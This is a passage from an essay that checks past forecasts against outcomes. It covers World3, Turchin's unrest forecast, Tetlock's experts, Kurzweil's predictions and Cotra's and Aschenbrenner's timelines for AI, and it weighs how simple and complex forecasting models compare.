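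Graham Turner's *Is Global Collapse Imminent?* (2014) had found the book's forecasts accurate after forty years, with the data closest to the business-as-usual run. Herrington instead found that the second and third runs in the table fitted best. A run counted as a match only if it came within 20 per cent of the latest figure and within 50 per cent of its rate of change, and its typical error over the whole period was below 20 per cent.

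World3's agreement with the data is weak evidence for a coming collapse. Only one of the two best-fitting runs ends in collapse, and Herrington notes that the four runs diverge much more after 2020. The 1960 population formula also fitted well for three decades before it failed. The modellers had recalibrated World3 to data up to about 1990, so a good match with those years does not test the newer version.

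Economists, including Robert Solow, objected that the model had no prices. In a real economy, a scarce metal becomes expensive, and people use less of it or find substitutes. This is a serious omission, and fossil fuels did turn out to be more plentiful than the 1972 run assumed. So a model can include population, food, industry, resources and pollution and still leave out a factor that changes the answer. Another recalibration of World3, by Nebel and colleagues, now allows a sharper test. According to the website Resilience, it found that world industrial output should start to fall in the mid-2020s and population in the mid-2030s.

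### Turchin's forecast for the 2010s

Peter Turchin's forecast used fewer factors and committed itself to a decade. In a letter to *Nature* in 2010, he wrote that the next ten years would probably bring growing instability in the United States and western Europe. He relied on structural-demographic theory, which the sociologist Jack Goldstone had developed to explain revolutions in early modern states. Turchin and Korotayev (2020), in *The 2010 structural-demographic forecast for the 2010–2020 decade*, describe the calculation:

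political stress = pressure from the population × competition within the elite × weakness of the state

Pressure from the population rises when wages lag behind national income per person, when more people live in cities and when more people are in their twenties. Elite competition rises when there are more wealthy and ambitious people for each government post, and when each of them gets a smaller share of the elite's income. State weakness is government debt as a share of national income, multiplied by the share of people who distrust the government.

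Because the factors multiply, moderate changes in several of them can produce a large change in the result. Suppose wages fall by a fifth relative to income per person, which raises the first factor by 25 per cent, while debt rises from 60 to 90 per cent of national income and distrust from 60 to 80 per cent. State weakness then doubles, from 0.36 to 0.72, and political stress rises to 2.5 times its original level even if nothing changes within the elite.

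Turchin and Korotayev checked the forecast against a database of protests that ran to 2018. Anti-government demonstrations and riots in the United States both became about ten times as frequent after 2010, and Britain had a similar rise. The forecast's success has some value as evidence because unrest had been falling for decades before 2010, so extending the trend would have given the wrong prediction.

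However, the forecast did not say how much unrest, or what kind, would count as growing instability. Peaceful demonstrations were five times as common as riots in the United States after 2010, whereas riots had dominated in the 1960s. Unrest also rose in France, Italy and Spain, for which nobody had built a full model. Turchin and Korotayev treat this as a sign that the same pressures were present there, but a shared shock such as the financial crisis of 2008 could also explain it. They acknowledge that closely connected countries are not independent cases.

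Díaz-Téllez and Mejía-Ríos point out that the model's own developers carried out the check, and that one accurate forecast cannot validate a whole research programme. Of the 35 works on structural-demographic theory in their review, 16 apply it to a case and only two test it. Most of the applications report a good fit without specifying what would have counted as a bad one. A forecast of only whether unrest will rise or fall has a fair chance of being right by luck, so Turchin's theory needs a longer record of forecasts, including some for countries where it predicts calm.

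### Tests of simple and complex models

In *Simple versus complex forecasting*, Green and Armstrong (2015) reviewed research on forecasting in general and found 97 comparisons of simple and complex methods in 32 papers. Simple methods did as well or better in 84 per cent of the comparisons. In the 25 papers that gave figures, the complex methods' errors were 27 per cent larger on average.

Critics of multi-factor models could misuse this result, because Green and Armstrong call a method simple if the people who use its forecasts can understand it, however many variables it has. In one of their examples, which concerns television audiences for sporting events, a model with one causal variable had errors 37 per cent smaller than models with two or three, but the forecasters had only 34 past events from which to estimate the effects. In another, the political scientist Andreas Graefe forecast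 American presidential elections by combining all 27 variables from nine established models with equal weights. His errors were 48 per cent smaller than those of the typical model and 29 per cent smaller than those of the best one.

Graefe could use 27 factors safely because he weighted them equally, so he needed to know only the direction of each factor's effect, not its strength. The problem with complicated forecasts is therefore often the number of things to estimate, not the number of causes. Equal weights would be little help in dating a singularity, because the answer depends on the exact strengths. In the model of AI research by Cunningham and colleagues, for example, a total of 0.8 means that progress slows and 1.2 means that it explodes.

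Green and Armstrong decided for themselves which methods were complex, and called their estimate rough. Many of their comparisons also concern monthly business data over a year or so. Later evidence favours simple methods less where data are plentiful. In the M5 forecasting competition of 2020, which used daily sales of thousands of Walmart products, the winning machine-learning method was over 20 per cent more accurate than the best simple benchmark.

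Goldstone's later work is closer to forecasting how societies change. In *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability* (2010), Goldstone, Bates and colleagues tried to predict civil wars and the collapse of democracies two years ahead. They expected to need many variables with complicated interactions. After testing a large number, they kept four: regime type, infant mortality, whether at least four neighbouring countries had armed conflicts, and whether the state discriminated against a minority. This model classified about 82 per cent of cases correctly, compared with 71 per cent for a rival set of ten variables on the same cases. Neural networks did not do substantially better than the four-variable model.

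They then tested the model as if they were forecasting each year from 1995 to 2004, using only data available before that year. The 20% of countries that the model rated most at risk contained 18 of the 21 outbreaks.

| Rating, counting each country once for each year | Outbreak | No outbreak | Share with an outbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest fifth | 18 | 233 | 7% |
| All others | 3 | 992 | 0.3% |

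The model therefore identified dangerous places well, but about thirteen in every fourteen warnings were false alarms. It used few variables, but instability may still have many causes. One variable can reflect several causes, as long as they keep changing together. Infant mortality, for instance, probably reflects poverty, poor health care and weak government.

That condition may not last. *The Future is a Moving Target* (Bowlsby, Chenoweth and colleagues, 2019) found that the model by Goldstone and colleagues was most accurate in the period used to test it and relatively inaccurate afterwards. The Arab uprisings alone did not explain the decline, and the paper concluded that the drivers of instability change over time. This is a problem for both simple and complex models, especially when they forecast decades ahead.

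### Thirteen thousand variables

The largest test of whether more information improves forecasts concerned individual lives. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes the Fragile Families Challenge, in which 160 teams received data on 4,242 American families. The data included 12,942 variables for each family, most of them covering the years from a child's birth to age nine. The teams predicted six outcomes at age fifteen, including school grades, eviction and whether a parent had lost a job. They could see these outcomes for half of the families and had to predict them for the rest.

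The best entries scored about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes, on a scale where 0 is no better than guessing the average and 1 is perfect. A simple model with four variables was only slightly worse than the winners and beat many of the other entries. It used the mother's education, race and marital status at the birth, and an earlier measure of the outcome or something closely related.

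To find out why, Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families. One girl's father had died after the period the data covered, and her grades had collapsed. A boy had spent a term studying in the basement, where he played video games, and his grades recovered once his mother moved him upstairs. The researchers did not find a short list of missing variables that would have made the predictions accurate.

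An individual life is harder to predict than an average over millions of people, so these low scores don't show that world output or AI progress is equally unpredictable. But thousands of extra variables added little even though the teams had more than two thousand families to learn from. Someone modelling a whole civilisation has far fewer cases from which to learn what each variable does.

### Hedgehogs and foxes

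For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected more than 80,000 forecasts from 284 experts on politics and economics over about two decades. He typically asked them how likely something was to stay the same, increase or decrease. As a group, they did slightly worse than someone who always gave the three possibilities equal chances.

Tetlock divided forecasters into hedgehogs and foxes, a distinction he borrowed from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. Hedgehogs explain events through one big idea, while foxes combine many smaller ones and are more willing to change their minds. The foxes were clearly more accurate. The hedgehogs did worst on long-term forecasts in their own field, where they knew enough to explain away facts that didn't fit. They also tended to give extreme probabilities, so they were further off when they were wrong.

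Tetlock's comparison of foxes and hedgehogs is the best-known evidence against forecasting from a single driver, but it concerns how people think, not how many variables a formal model should have. Simple rules that extended recent trends beat most of the experts, foxes included, and more elaborate statistical models did better still. Considering many possibilities also led to errors. When Tetlock asked experts to imagine in detail how the future might unfold, they found so many scenarios plausible that their probabilities added up to well over 100 per cent, and foxes were more prone to this than hedgehogs.

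In later tournaments, Tetlock and colleagues identified "superforecasters", people who stayed unusually accurate from year to year. Slides by Parus Analytics, political scientist Philip Schrodt's consultancy, describe them as foxes and put their accuracy on political events close to that of statistical models like the one by Goldstone and colleagues. A formula with four variables can therefore do about as well as careful people who weigh many considerations.

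### Kurzweil's predictions

Kurzweil has made more dated predictions from computing trends than almost anyone. In 2010 he reviewed 147 that he had made for 2009, mostly in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), and counted 86 per cent as correct or essentially correct. Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, had volunteers judge the book's predictions for 2009 independently. They rated a little over 40 per cent as true or weakly true. When Armstrong repeated this with the predictions for 2019, the share was about a quarter. The volunteers' ratings are better evidence than Kurzweil's own, although many of the predictions were vague enough for honest judges to disagree.

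The totals mix statements about machines with statements about how people would use them. These examples, all from the 1999 book, show the difference between the two kinds but are too few to give a success rate for either.

| Prediction | Subject | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A 1,000-dollar computer does a trillion calculations a second by 2009 | Hardware | About right, if one counts graphics chips |
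| People create most text by speaking to computers by 2009 | Use | Wrong |
| The economy expands continuously in the ten years to 2009 | Economy | Wrong, with American recessions in 2001 and from 2007 to 2009 |
| A 4,000-dollar computer matches the brain by 2019 | Hardware | Too early |
| People rarely use paper books by 2019 | Use | Wrong |
| Nearly all roads have automated driving systems by 2019 | Use | Wrong |
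| Machines pass the Turing test by 2029 | Ability | Largely right, and early |

Even Kurzweil's hardware forecast for 2019 was well off. He expected 4,000 dollars to buy the computing power of a human brain, which he put at 20 million billion calculations a second. Adjusted for inflation, that sum would have bought about five top consumer graphics cards in 2019, which together did about a fortieth of that many calculations even at low precision. The forecast was about five years early at his rate of one doubling a year, and more than ten years early at one doubling every two years.

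Kurzweil's forecast for the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation, has held up much better. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen found that judges in five-minute conversations took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73 per cent of the time. Kurzweil bet on a stricter version lasting hours, but few experts in 1999 expected machines to come this close before 2029.

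Max More would have expected his failed predictions about driving, books and the economy. The computers he predicted more or less arrived, but their effects also depended on safety, habits and credit. Geoffrey Hinton made a similar mistake when he based a forecast about radiologists on what AI would be able to do.

### How much computing is enough?

To predict the date of human-level AI from a trend in computing, a forecaster must know how much computation such AI requires. In 1988 Hans Moravec estimated that the brain does about 10 trillion operations a second, and he expected supercomputers to match it by 2010. The Japanese Earth Simulator passed that speed in 2002, but human-level AI did not follow because nobody had the software for it.

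Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, made the most detailed forecast of this kind in 2020. She estimated how much computation it would take to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. One of her reference points was the computation a brain does while a person grows up, about 10²⁴ operations. Another was all the computation done by animals' nervous systems during evolution, about 10⁴¹. If training computation grows four- to fivefold a year, it takes 24 to 28 years to get from the lower figure to the higher one, so even a perfect forecast of computing would leave the date uncertain by about that long.

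Cotra gave weight to several such reference points and added assumptions about chip prices, spending and algorithms. Her forecast therefore had more than one factor, although people often describe it as based on computing. Her median date was about 2050, which she moved to about 2040 in 2022. She assumed that better algorithms would halve the computation needed every two to three years, but Ho and colleagues later estimated that it had been halving about every eight months.

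It is too early to judge Cotra's dates. A mathematician working with Claude produced a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, so a median of 2050 now looks late for mathematical ability. But she was forecasting effects on the world, and AI's measured effect on productivity was still small in 2026.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave a much earlier date in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He added up growth in computing, better algorithms and improvements that let models use tools and work for longer. These had turned GPT-2 into GPT-4 in four years, so he thought a comparable jump by 2027 could plausibly produce AI able to do an AI researcher's work. By late 2026, agents at OpenAI could complete nearly half of research tasks lasting two to four hours, which is much closer to his forecast than most people expected in 2024. They still fell well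 short of the human method in Epoch AI's experiment, so his date could turn out slightly too early or about right.

### Scored forecasts of AI

Forecasters who draw on many ideas have not done well at predicting what AI can do. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock co-founded, asked superforecasters and AI specialists how likely AI was to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The superforecasters said 2.3 per cent on average and the specialists 8.6 per cent. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

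A year before that survey, the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt had commissioned professional forecasters to predict the best score an AI would have achieved by June 2022 on MATH, a set of competition problems. Their median forecast was 12.7 per cent, and the actual score was 50.3 per cent. In both cases, people who were good at forecasting politics underestimated a technology that was improving unusually fast. They were misled by their habit of expecting little change, which serves them well on most political questions. However, both examples come from mathematics, the field where AI has advanced fastest, so they aren't enough to judge how well these forecasters would predict AI in general.

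Scored forecasts of economic effects are scarcer. In 2025 Dario Amodei made one prediction about what AI would be able to do and one about its effect on jobs. In March he said that AI would be writing 90 per cent of code within three to six months. That was too early for the software industry as a whole, but by 2026 his company reported a share above 80 per cent. In May he said that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs and raise unemployment to between 10 and 20 per cent within one to five years. The effects on jobs were still small in 2026, but this forecast runs until May 2030 and could still come true.
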